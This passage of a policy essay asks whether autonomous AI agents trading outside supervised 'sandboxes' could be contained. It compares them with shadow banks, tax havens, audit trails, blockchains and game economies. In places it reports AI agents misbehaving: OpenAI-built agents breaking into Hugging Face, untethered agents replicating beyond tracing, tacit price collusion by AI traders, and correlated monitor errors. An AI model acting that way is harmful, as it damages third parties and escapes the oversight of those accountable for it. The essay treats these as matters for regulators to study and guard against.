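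Interest rates are another reason for caution. On loans that met the standards of the mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, online lenders charged 0.13 percentage points more than banks charged similar borrowers in the same postcode and quarter, so these customers weren't leaving banks for a cheaper loan. Buchak and colleagues think they were paying for convenience, though the difference could also be explained by online lenders being better at charging each borrower as much as that borrower would pay.

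### Corporate loans that banks really sold

Counties with weak banks may also have different borrowers. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by studying syndicated loans, in which several lenders each hold a share of one company's debt. It uses US supervisors' confidential records of who owned these shares from 1993 to 2014. It compares banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year, so trouble at the borrower can't explain why one bank sold and another didn't. Banks with less regulatory capital were more likely to sell, especially nonperforming loans, which banks must hold more capital against. Nonbanks bought a significant portion of the shares sold.

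How much nonbanks bought is less certain. When the banks in a syndicate had one standard deviation less capital, nonbanks funded 3.25 percentage points more of the loan, an increase equal to 14% of their average share. Unlike the same-loan design, that estimate compares different loans, so it could partly reflect other differences between them. Irani and colleagues therefore add a test that is closer to an experiment than anything else in these studies. It uses the US version of Basel III, the international capital rules agreed after the crisis. Details of the US version left some banks short of capital for reasons unrelated to their corporate lending. Those banks also sold loans, and nonbanks again replaced their funding.

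Unlike the conduits, the buyers had no ties to the selling banks and no guarantee from them. The risk did leave the banks, but borrowers were not protected. In 2008 companies whose loans depended more on nonbanks found credit harder to renew. The prices of such loans also fell further. A pre-crisis nonbank share one standard deviation higher accounts for about a fifth of the average fall. Both effects were stronger where the nonbanks' own funding could disappear quickly, as at hedge funds and broker-dealers. Irani and colleagues do not conclude whether nonbank lending did more harm than good, since it may also have made credit cheaper in normal years.

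### Whether agents outside would depend on operators inside

These studies are good evidence that capital rules caused some lending to move, but they don't show how software agents, which may move far faster than banks, would respond to a rule. The changes in banks' cost of capital were modest compared with sealing off a market, and no lender in the data could change its behaviour overnight because a supplier had updated its model. The estimates also describe particular rules in particular loan markets, so nobody has a basis for converting 3.4 points of mortgage share into a share of agent trade.

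The case of the conduits suggests looking for what a market outside the regulatory perimeter still depends on inside it. About three-quarters of the conduits' commercial paper had a credit or liquidity guarantee, and conduits with weaker guarantees shrank most in the run. Regulators could therefore have restrained conduits without any authority over them, by requiring banks to hold full capital against the guarantees. Acharya and colleagues think this would most probably have discouraged banks from setting up conduits.

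Shadow mortgage lenders relied on government support instead. They kept at most 7.5% of their loans, and by 2015 nearly 80% of the online lenders' loans had some form of government backing. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) find in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* that shadow banks replace banks in loans that are easy to sell but are limited where a lender has to fund the loan itself. Even the independent buyers of corporate loans may have had some link to banks. Irani and colleagues cite research by Kim, Plosser and Santos showing that after supervisory guidance became stricter, nonbanks took on more lending and may have borrowed from banks to do it.

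Agents outside a sandbox could depend on operators inside it for supplies or for guarantees. Dependence on supplies makes containment easier. If the agents rent their models and computing from those operators, the operators can stop the trade by refusing to serve them, at least until the agents find another supplier. Guarantees bring losses back into the sandbox. For example, a company that runs a supervised marketplace might lend its name to an unsupervised one and promise merchants a refund whenever an agent there fails to pay. The company would then bear losses from trades outside the sandbox, as banks did with the conduits.

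Dependence on supplies seems likely wherever agents run on commercial models, but dependence on guarantees is harder to predict. Conduits needed guarantees to get top ratings for their commercial paper, because money market funds could buy only top-rated paper. An agent market where customers pay on delivery may not need a guarantor, but one that holds customers' balances probably would.

Moody's reports named each conduit's sponsor and the type of guarantee, and a register of agent markets could record the same things. For supplies, researchers could first measure the share of outside agents' computing and model use that inside operators provide. A high share would not prove dependence, because the agents might have a second supplier ready. An outage would be a better test. Researchers could compare markets that relied heavily on the failed operator with markets that hardly used it, before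 and after the outage, much as Acharya and colleagues compared conduits around 9 August 2007. If trade in the reliant markets recovered within hours while the operator was still down, cutting off access would do little to contain the agents. For guarantees, it would be useful to record who compensated customers after a failure and whether a contract required them to. An operator might pay voluntarily to protect its reputation, so a register of contracts alone could miss part of the risk.

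## Many competing jurisdictions compared with a few AI operators

Denying service to agents outside a sandbox works only if they can't buy the same service elsewhere. Dozens of jurisdictions compete for offshore wealth, while only a few companies supply advanced AI models and the processors that run them, so agents look easier to contain than money. Governments first tried to open up tax havens through separate treaties and later through one agreement among most countries, and comparing the two approaches can test how much coverage matters.

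### Treaties that moved deposits elsewhere

In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened tax havens with economic sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. Within five days every haven had promised to comply, and by the end of the year the havens had signed more than 300. A treaty let French tax officials, for example, ask Switzerland about a particular taxpayer, but only if they already had well-documented grounds for suspicion.

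*The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) measured the effect with confidential quarterly data on the bank deposits that each country's residents held in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. It compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty with pairs that did not. A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%. Some of those deposits belonged to companies that the treaties didn't affect, so if tax evaders owned half of the total, their deposits fell by about 22%.

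Most of the money that moved did not return to its owners' home countries. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. When France signed a treaty with one haven, French deposits rose by about 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with France, and did not rise in those that had one. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. In taped conversations with one of France's richest people, her wealth manager suggested moving $160 million from two undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. The money went back to France after the tapes became public.

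The evidence that deposits shifted between havens is good but not conclusive. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax, didn't respond to the treaties, so the shift probably doesn't reflect a general decline in the havens that signed. But when Johannesen and Zucman controlled for all yearly changes in each haven and each depositor's country, they still found a modest fall in deposits under the treaties but could no longer detect the shift. Depositors also reacted to new treaties but not to changes in a haven's own law that had the same legal effect, perhaps because they didn't notice those changes, whereas AI agents that read legal texts might notice both.

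Nearly a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens. These treaties counted toward the 12 that a haven needed, but didn't expose its customers to the countries where they owed tax. A full network between 52 havens and about 220 countries and territories would have needed around 11,000 treaties. An industry pledge on agents could fail in the same way if it counted signatures, since a cloud company could sign agreements with partners whose agents never use its services. The share of agent activity that the agreements cover would be a better measure.

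### What automatic exchange changed

The Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which countries began to apply in 2016, replaced requests with automatic reports. Banks and other financial firms identify their foreign account holders and report balances and income every year to the local tax authority, which passes the data to the holders' home countries. By 2022 the system linked 118 tax administrations. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore tax evasion fell to about a third of its earlier level in ten years.

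According to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), that estimate relies on Danish tax data, which suggest that automatic exchange closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap, but other countries may have achieved less. The wealth that tax havens report is still about 40% below the estimated true amount. Before the reforms, owners failed to report more than 90% of offshore wealth. If all of the missing 40% is hidden, the hidden share has fallen by a little more than half, though this comparison is rough because a reporting gap is not the same as evasion.

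The wealth largely stayed offshore. Using data from 26 countries, Boas, Collin and colleagues find that cross-border wealth is still concentrated in tax havens. Seeing the money is most of what a tax office needs, because it can then tax it. But an operator doesn't stop an agent from setting off a crash just by seeing it trade outside a sandbox. The success of automatic exchange is therefore better evidence that broad agreements can reveal who owns agents than that they can keep agents inside a market.

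The CRS made reporting both far more widespread and routine, and the Danish result doesn't separate the two effects. The old treaties were weak even where they applied. The United States made just 894 requests under more than 80 treaties from 2006 to 2010, although a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Parrinello cites research by Alstadsæter and colleagues, who found that repatriation of funds rose by up to 73% where havens enforced the CRS strongly and did not respond where they enforced it weakly. Partial coverage moved deposits, and near-complete coverage with automatic reports reduced concealment, but a haven that signs an agreement and enforces it weakly can still be used to hide money.

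People also found gaps in the CRS itself, and each could have a counterpart in a regime for agents.

| Gap in the CRS | What people did | Possible counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Property not covered | Put about 9% of the money leaving havens in 2013–2016 into UK real estate | Selling a service that the rules don't list |
| Owners of "active" companies exempt | Described companies that only held investments as active businesses | Describing a trading agent as an internal tool |
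| Reports can follow a purchased citizenship | Bought a passport, sometimes for as little as $100,000 | Giving the agent a nominal owner in a lenient state |
| Banks could leave reporting to smaller firms | Held accounts through funds and trust companies | Renting processors through a small reseller |

Leaked data from a major bank on the Isle of Man show how large the last gap can be. The bank itself did not have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of CRS countries held there, because that duty fell on funds, brokers and trust companies. Clients controlled some of these firms and so were in effect reporting on themselves. Parrinello recommends making banks report every account they maintain. The equivalent for agents would be to make the company that owns the processors check who uses them, even when it sells access through resellers.

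### How few operators there are

The number of operators depends on which part of the supply chain one counts. In a rough list of the leading companies, most are in two countries.

| Supply | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Mistral (France) |
| Large cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent | Mostly smaller providers |
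| Advanced AI chips | Nvidia, AMD (design) | Huawei (design) | TSMC in Taiwan (manufacture) |

Some companies appear more than once, so there are fewer independent decision-makers than names. Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated, since TSMC makes the advanced processors for both Nvidia and AMD. But a chip maker normally has no say in what a processor runs after selling it, whereas a cloud provider can end a customer's access at any time.

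The AI supply chain involves more parties closer to the customer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a developer that trains a model, one or more deployers that adapt it, and a user who sets its goal. Developers know the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, while users know the purpose but may not know the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single company controls the whole chain and that regulators should not put the entire burden on one. Microsoft, a large cloud provider, funded the research and would benefit from an argument against placing every duty on suppliers, though the paper also argues for bringing suppliers within the scope of regulation.

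Divided knowledge is a bigger problem for assigning blame than for containment. A cloud provider can cut off a customer without understanding why the customer's agents misbehaved. But it needs to know which customer to cut off, and a deployer or merchant further down the chain may be the one who has that information.

### Why computing is easier to withhold than money

An agent needs computing power for every step it takes, so it has to keep buying that power or own the hardware, whereas money needs no continuing supply of anything. Once a deposit has moved from Zurich to Singapore, the Swiss bank no longer controls it, but a cloud provider can stop the agents running on an account by closing it. Advanced processors also come from a few factories, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay on whether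 financial penalties could restrain AI agents, calls computing the clearest place to start demanding credentials.

A haven for computing also has limited capacity. A bank in Hong Kong can record another billion dollars without building anything, whereas a data centre can run only as many agents as its processors allow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all agents together need 100 units of computing and that providers outside an agreement have 5 units to spare. If strict rules give agents that use 30 units a reason to move, at most 5 units' worth can move until someone builds more capacity. Competition for those 5 units also raises their price, which increases the running cost c in the threshold model and makes moving unprofitable for some agents that would otherwise gain from it.

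Partial coverage may therefore work better for agents than it did for deposits, at least for a few years. After that, high prices outside would reward anyone who built data centres there. The limit also applies to processing, not to the value of trade. An agent that moves millions of dollars between accounts may need less computing than one that edits a film, so the 5 units would go to whoever could pay most, and some of those buyers could be fraudsters.

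Providers can withhold computing more easily than they can see how customers use it. A provider knows who pays the bill and how many processors the customer uses, but it usually can't tell from that alone whether the customer is running trading agents or ordinary business software.

Controlling who can train a model gives much less control over who can run it. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips for weeks or months, and the chips have to work closely together, so small suppliers can't easily share the job. Running the finished model takes far fewer. If training took 50,000 chips and a single copy ran on eight, a supplier with 800 chips could not train the model but could run 100 copies, each serving many agents. An agreement that covers only the largest data centres could therefore limit who makes new frontier models but barely affect where agents trade. A developer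 can still decide who uses a model if it keeps the parameters private, but it loses that control once anyone can download and run the model.

### Operators in rival states

An operator that insists on knowing every agent's owner may lose customers to one that doesn't. Havens faced the same problem in 2009, when deposits moved from those that signed many treaties to those that signed few. A small group of operators should find it easier to agree on a common rule than 52 havens did, provided their governments want them to.

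Large economies wanted the information covered by the tax agreements, the havens were mostly small, and a threat of sanctions was enough to make them promise within days to sign. A regime for agents would lack this advantage because most AI capacity is in the United States and China, which no outside coalition could threaten in the same way. Many small states could sign an agreement on agents and still leave its coverage far from complete.

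The CRS reduced concealment even though the United States, the world's largest financial centre, has never joined. The United States runs its own system, which requires foreign financial firms to report accounts held by Americans. This suggests that an agreement can achieve something even if a major power stays out. But that country might offer agents a lot of computing power outside the agreement, and it could use its own rules to demand information without giving the same in return.

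Governments may also compete for AI companies as havens competed for deposits. Small states can compete less on computing than on tax because they depend on imported chips. But they can offer a legal home without owning any processors, and Argentina's government proposed one in 2026.

### Argentina's automated companies

In late May 2026, President Javier Milei sent Congress a draft companies law that provides for "automated companies" (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). Article 14, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, defines one as a company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. Such a company is liable with its own assets for damage its systems cause.

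Article 14 concerns staff and does not mention shareholders, though press accounts often describe the proposal as letting AI agents own companies. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that the company would have rights and assets, and that the program would not become a legal person. In the Financial Times, Milei went further than Article 14, writing that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required", as quoted by Futurism. iProfesional also cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who found that the original text allowed AI agents to sit on boards in place of people.

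According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), the draft's most autonomous type of company, which operates through programmed rules on a blockchain, still needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. It also needs a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply.

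The bill is still before the Senate, and the original draft's provision for companies without humans may not survive, according to iProfesional. A Senate committee resumed debate on the bill in August, Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado*. That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling party's senators, said they would seek to require accountable humans in automated companies. A separate bill in the lower house also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title.

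Argentina's government is openly competing for business. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, told senators in June that the law would attract companies from around the world, which would pay profit tax in Argentina. La Nación's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* reports that an opposition senator asked what the international body that combats money laundering would think. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that AI corporations could become experts in legal loopholes and regulatory arbitrage (La Nación, 2026). Milei answered in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that a victim is better off with a company whose assets a court can reach than with no protection. He added that automated companies would face the same penalties as companies with human managers.

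Milei's point is sound if the alternative is an agent with nobody behind it, but weaker if the alternative is an agent whose owner a court can identify, because a company can have very few assets. In the threshold model, suppose a company moves $1 million of business outside a rule that costs 2%, and evasion costs 0.5% plus a fixed $1,000. If the company owns only $10,000, a fine can take at most 1% of that business, even if it is certain to be caught. After the fine and the 0.5% evasion cost, it still gains 0.5%, or $5,000, which is more than the fixed cost. A conventional company can also have few assets, but its managers may go to prison.

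Pearson considers a minimum capital requirement for agents, which would raise the possible loss, but points out that setting it too high would push activity elsewhere and that different jurisdictions could set different amounts. Companies have long needed lawyers to compare jurisdictions, but she expects the task to be trivial for a sufficiently capable AI system.

Argentina's plan would weaken legal accountability more than it would weaken control over computing. A company registered in Buenos Aires could run its agents on an American cloud provider's processors, and the provider could still refuse to serve it. But The Next Web notes that Argentina is also offering incentives for large AI data centres, aimed at the same investors. If both plans succeeded, Argentina could provide a legal home and computing power, though it would still need chips from abroad.

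### Agents that nobody can trace

Pearson calls an agent "untethered" if there is no practical way to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. This could happen if someone releases an agent on purpose or dies while it is still running. Agents might also create other agents until a court can no longer connect the last one to whoever started the first. She also includes a shell company with a registered owner but no money, because victims would have nobody worth suing. An automated company with few assets could fit that description, but the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 did not, because OpenAI had built them and was using them.

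Pearson assumes that untethered agents will exist and does not estimate how many. She presents her essay as an exploration, not a recommendation. Its most useful proposal for containment comes from the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who borrows from maritime law. A ship without a nationality is open to enforcement for that reason alone. Rajagopalan would treat an unregistered agent the same way, so that any law-abiding provider could refuse to serve it without anyone first having to find its owner.

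Like the tax agreements, this approach depends on coverage. A single provider that accepted unregistered agents could run as many as its processors could handle. Pearson also lists privately owned hardware and stolen credentials as ways around the rule, and an agent could pay a person to open an account for it. Banks have similar trouble with companies that stand in for their owners. Tax authorities that shared data with the EU Tax Observatory could match 82% to 96% of the accounts that individuals held directly. In Denmark and Great Britain, they could match only 60% of the companies that hold investments to their true owners.

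Courts can sometimes find people behind an entity that claims to have no managers. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* mentions a US federal court that found a blockchain-based organisation could count as a general partnership, which removed its limited liability. That approach only works if there are members a claimant can sue. If an untethered agent has no such members, cutting off its supplies may be the only way to stop it.

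### The missing physical border

Offshore money, like an AI agent, can move without crossing a physical border, so this ability alone does not make agents harder to contain than money. The French fortune in the tapes could have gone from Switzerland to Singapore through changes to bank ledgers while its owner stayed in France. The move would have changed which country's law applied to the bank holding the money. This is the border between states that Goodhart and Lastra describe.

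The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) works without border checks, through licensed firms that must identify their customers and can lose money or their licence if they don't. Cloud providers, model developers and payment firms could have a similar duty for agents. An agent is more tied to a physical place than a deposit is, since it can act only while a processor somewhere is running it. The important question is whether it can reach processors, customers and money without going through a firm that the authorities can penalise.

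The border claim misses a difference between agents and deposits. A bank deposit has to be in somebody's name, even if that name belongs to a shell company, whereas a program can run without any record of an owner, and one person can start thousands of copies. A rule that tracked individual agents would have to deal with copies constantly appearing and disappearing. Tracking the accounts that pay for processors would be simpler, because they are fewer and last longer.

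The advantage of having few operators depends on how much computing is available elsewhere. It is greatest for training new frontier models and for trade that needs a lot of processing, because neither can easily move to small suppliers. A few uncovered data centres could be enough for trade that needs little processing, so agents doing that trade may be no easier to contain than deposits were in 2009. If the United States and China both made their cloud providers refuse agents without a known owner, little capacity would be left for such agents. If only one of them did, the other's providers could host a large share of the agents turned away.

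## What complete transaction records have achieved in digital economies

An operator has to identify a harmful agent before shutting it out. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to act too fast for humans to oversee in real time, so investigators would have to search the logs for whatever automatic safeguards had missed.

A log of every trade may still omit who is behind the accounts, why they made a trade, or how it relates to events elsewhere, and there may be no one reading the log who understands it. Regulators and companies have encountered these problems in stock markets, banking, blockchains and online games.

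### The audit trail for US stock markets

US shares temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in value during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Schiffrin (2025), in *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT*, recalls that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took months to reconstruct the crash because exchanges and brokers each held part of the data. The SEC responded with the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in listed US shares and options.

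The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) includes orders that never led to a trade, which an older system for requesting data from brokers leaves out. Investigators need these orders to detect spoofing, in which a trader moves the price by placing orders they intend to cancel. A log of trade between AI agents would likewise need to record offers and withdrawals as well as completed deals.

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in 2010, adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a plan in 2016. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the exchanges declared it fully implemented only in July 2024. A company that logs its own platform could move much faster, since it wouldn't have to get more than two dozen exchanges and some 3,300 brokers to report in one format. A log covering several companies' platforms would face the same problem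 as the CAT, because those companies would have to agree on a format.

In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to take in about 58 billion records a day and cost $55.8 million a year to run. By 2024 the CAT was taking in 154 trillion events a year, or about 610 billion per trading day, and its first budget for 2025 was $249 million. But the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) gives cloud fees of $135 million for 2024, which is less than a dollar per million events. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to stop an operator from logging agent trades.

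The CAT needs time to connect the records of an order that passes through several firms, so it is slower than its supporters sometimes suggest. Schiffrin, for example, quotes a description of it as a real-time feed. Until the recent cutbacks, regulators received a provisional version of the records on the evening after the trade and the final one on the morning of the fifth day. They could use records that arrived on this schedule to build a case against a trader, but not to interrupt a crash that lasts minutes.

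SEC staff used the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to investigate an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, in which one man traded ahead of large orders from another man's employer. The CAT helped them find the trades and work out how he profited, and the SEC brought charges in December 2022. Schiffrin, whose employer campaigns to keep the CAT, cites this case but doesn't say how many others there have been, so the CAT's overall effect on misconduct is unclear.

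According to Cook, in *CAT Should Be Modified to Cease Collecting Personal Information on Retail Investors*, regulators can tell from the trading data, without names, whether one party is behind several seemingly unrelated accounts. Cook heads FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, whose subsidiary built and runs the CAT. He nevertheless argued for removing investors' personal details, because a central store of them attracts hackers and most investors will never face an inquiry.

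The SEC has since removed those details and approved other cuts. Mondaq's *The CAT’s New Diet* lists the estimated savings from the March 2026 amendment.

| Change in 2026 | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|
| No names, addresses or birth dates (January) | $7–9 million |
| Deletion of data older than three years, and of some data sooner | $23.5–32 million |
| No reprocessing of records that arrive late | $12.5–17 million |
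| Simpler method of generating anonymous customer numbers | $4–6 million |
| No online search tool, which regulators used relatively little | $2.5–3.5 million |
| Provisional links between records only on request | $2–3 million |

Regulators who want a customer's name now have to ask the broker. Cook thinks the extra time would not materially impede most investigations, and regulators can still use the anonymous customer numbers to link one person's trades across brokers. This works because a licensed broker knows each customer. An agent market could also keep names out of its log, but only if some firm had checked who owned each agent and had to name the owner when asked.

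The argument over who should run and pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) continues. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of it and fund it through congressional appropriations. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC still considers the CAT necessary but found it hard to administer through 29 separate owners. Competing AI companies that shared a log could have the same difficulty.

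### Suspicious activity reports

When a US bank suspects that a transaction involves crime, it must file a suspicious activity report, which includes two things that a trade log leaves out, the customer's name and the reason for suspicion. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them.

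Few reports of suspicious transactions lead to visible action. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 the institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports. If that rate held for all of them, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that investigators in the European Union pursued about 10% of reports.

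Follow-up doesn't capture every use of the reports. An investigator who already has a suspect can search old reports for the name, and the bank may never hear about it. The Bank Policy Institute's members also pay for the filing and would like to do less of it. Still, banks have an incentive to file too many reports, since they risk a penalty for missing a crime and very little for reporting an innocent customer. An operator fined for every fraud it missed would have the same reason to flag almost anything, and someone else would have to review what it flagged.

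### Blockchains that anyone can read

A public blockchain is a ledger of payments that anyone can download. It records which address paid which, how much and when, but not who controls an address or what the payment was for. Companies such as Chainalysis, which sells tracing software, link some addresses to known exchanges, thieves and sanctioned organisations.

Chainalysis estimates that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the volume it tracks. Much of the increase over 2024 came from organisations under sanctions. Its estimates for past years also keep rising as analysts identify more illicit addresses. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $40.9 billion and said it would probably pass $51 billion. The payments were already on the ledger, but analysts had not yet linked them to criminals. The totals also leave out most crime that begins outside cryptocurrency,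 such as a drug sale paid for in cryptocurrency, because nothing on the ledger distinguishes the payment from any other.

Tracing stolen money is easier than getting it back. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and within a week the FBI publicly blamed North Korea. Two months later Bybit's chief executive said that about 69% of the money was still traceable and about 28% was not. Exchanges and other firms had frozen less than 4%, and investigators had no way to make the thieves return the rest.

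Recovering stolen funds has depended on something outside the ledger. Thieves stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016, and in 2022 US investigators seized more than 94,000 of them, then worth $3.6 billion. The ledger had helped lead investigators to a suspect, but they could take the coins only because a search warrant gave them access to his online files, where he kept the passwords to the addresses. If the operator of an agent market could freeze balances itself, it would be better placed than those investigators to recover stolen money, at least until the money left its platform.

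### Online games with a single operator

Online games are the closest precedent for a sandbox economy. Players of *World of Warcraft* earn gold by fighting monsters or selling goods to one another, and every trade passes through the servers of one company, Blizzard. It can inspect any trade, reverse it or delete the accounts involved without permission from a court or another company. Its rules forbid players to sell gold for real money.

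A large trade in game currency developed anyway. Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester, in *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"* (2008), estimated that about 400,000 people, mostly in China, earned an average of $145 a month by collecting currency and goods in online games to sell. He put global sales at about $500 million a year but thought they could be more than twice that. These figures are very rough, and at least one must be wrong, because wages alone would come to about $700 million a year, more than his central estimate of sales.

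Nobody could measure the gold trade well because buyers paid outside the game. A buyer paid a website in dollars, and a character in the game then handed over the gold. Blizzard's servers recorded the accounts, the amount and the exact second of the transfer, but not the dollar payment that would have distinguished a sale from the gifts friends often gave each other. Operators also had mixed motives, since in a subscription game the people who collect gold for a living pay a monthly fee too.

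In 2015 Blizzard introduced the WoW Token, an official way to buy gold in World of Warcraft with real money. A player buys a token from Blizzard for about $20 and sells it in the game for gold to another player, who gets a month's subscription. The token can't be used to turn gold back into cash, because Blizzard keeps the $20. It gives gold buyers a safe alternative to illegal sellers, but offers nothing to people who collect gold for a living, because they need wages. There is no good independent estimate of how much illegal trade the token replaced.

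An official channel can also damage the economy it serves. In 2012, Blizzard began letting *Diablo III* players sell items to one another for real money. It closed the market in 2014 because the point of the game was to find equipment, and buying it had undercut that. For an agent market, a channel like the WoW Token looks safer than one like the *Diablo III* auction because it lets value in from the human economy but lets much less out.

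Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, could see even more than Blizzard because it both sold the goods and hosted the trades. Players of *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* bought keys that opened boxes of decorative items, and they could trade the keys. In October 2019 Valve announced that fraud networks around the world had begun using keys to turn their gains into money. It believed that nearly all the keys people traded or resold by then came from fraud.

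Valve gave no data or method, so outsiders can't check the claim. If it is right, fraud had taken over almost an entire market even though Valve could see every sale. Valve responded by making all newly bought keys impossible to trade or resell. This did not require telling honest trades from dishonest ones, but it also stopped honest players from trading new keys. Few financial regulators could end transfers of an asset with a software update. This is the strongest evidence from games that having one operator makes containment easier, but the advantage came more from Valve's control over what players could transfer than from its transaction log.

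### A billion trades a day

Even with a perfect transaction record, crime is hard to detect if it is rare enough. Suppose an agent market handles a billion trades a day, of which one in a million, or 1,000, are illicit. A detector that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest trades would raise 990 true alarms and about a million false ones, so roughly one alarm in a thousand would be real.

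In general, if a share b of trades is illicit, and the detector catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

For half the alarms to be real, f has to be about as small as b, which is one in a million here. The example detector's f is a thousand times too high, even though it classifies 99.9% of trades correctly.

If human reviewers spent ten minutes on each alarm, the work would take about 167,000 hours a day, or some 21,000 full-time staff. At $30 an hour, that would cost $5 million a day. An AI reviewer that cost five cents per alarm would do the job for about $50,000 a day. AI could therefore solve the cost problem that overwhelms banks, but it would also have to be accurate. Suppose it recognises 99% of the true alarms.

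| False alarms that the AI reviewer wrongly upholds | False alarms left per day | True alarms left per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 980 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 980 | About half |
| 0.01% | 100 | 980 | 91% |

With an error rate of 0.1%, about 40 people could check everything that remained. But this calculation assumes that the reviewer and the detector make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag a charity's sudden burst of small payments as fraud, the review won't correct the error. Two systems built on the same model could easily make the same mistakes.

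Grouping trades by owner can help more than a better detector. Suppose the billion trades come from 10 million accounts that make 100 trades a day each, and 20 of those accounts each make 50 illicit trades a day. An honest account gets a false alarm about once every ten days, while each of the 20 gets about 50 alarms a day. If the operator investigates only accounts with at least five alarms in a day, it will find all 20 and, on average, fewer than one honest account. In practice it would investigate more honest accounts, because those with unusual businesses would set off repeated alarms. The operator also needs to know which accounts have the same owner, since an owner who spread 1,000 illicit trades across 1,000 accounts would almost never trigger five alarms on any one of them. The CAT's anonymous customer numbers are therefore worth keeping even without names.

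The tolerable error rate also depends on how the operator responds to an alarm. Delaying a million honest trades by a few seconds would affect only 0.1% of the day's business, but closing the accounts behind them would do far more damage.

### Records that no human can interpret

A log of agent trade could contain far more than a bank's records, including everything an agent read, wrote and computed. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, explains that engineers can record a neural network's inputs, internal activity and outputs, but often can't use the record to explain reliably why it made a complex decision. An agent's written reasoning is another output of the model, so it may not describe what produced the decision either.

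Brunnermeier calls the resulting problem asymmetric understanding, in which one side can predict the other's responses but is systematically misread in return. Economists usually worry instead about asymmetric information, where one side knows a fact that the other doesn't and an audit can reveal it. AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they may understand people well, while people may lack the concepts to interpret what an agent is doing.

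His main example is the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators could see the whole board and knew every rule, yet they thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. The move later helped AlphaGo win the game. The asymmetry disappeared once experts had worked out the move's logic, so it need not be permanent. But a supervisor who needs a week to understand a trade is too late to stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week just to trace the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents.

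Collusion shows most clearly why understanding matters. Human traders who fix prices usually have to talk to one another, so investigators look for their messages. Brunnermeier cites work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji on how AI traders could manipulate prices together without communicating or intending to. A complete log of their trades would contain the orders and prices but no agreement, because none would exist. The risk may depend on the type of system, since he also cites Anand and colleagues, who found that simpler trading programs, which learn by trial and error, coordinated more than language models did.

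Human approval of large trades would not fill the gap either. Brunnermeier points out that a person who can't understand a trade approves it blindly, so their approval provides someone to blame but no control over the trade.

Brunnermeier presents all this as an extreme scenario to prepare for, not a forecast, and he thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. Supervisors could use AI to read records at a scale no human examiner could match. He suggests that they should ideally have a more capable model than the firms they oversee, but he doesn't explain how a public body would get one before the companies that build them. The AI would also have to explain its findings to the people who act on them, which raises the original problem again.

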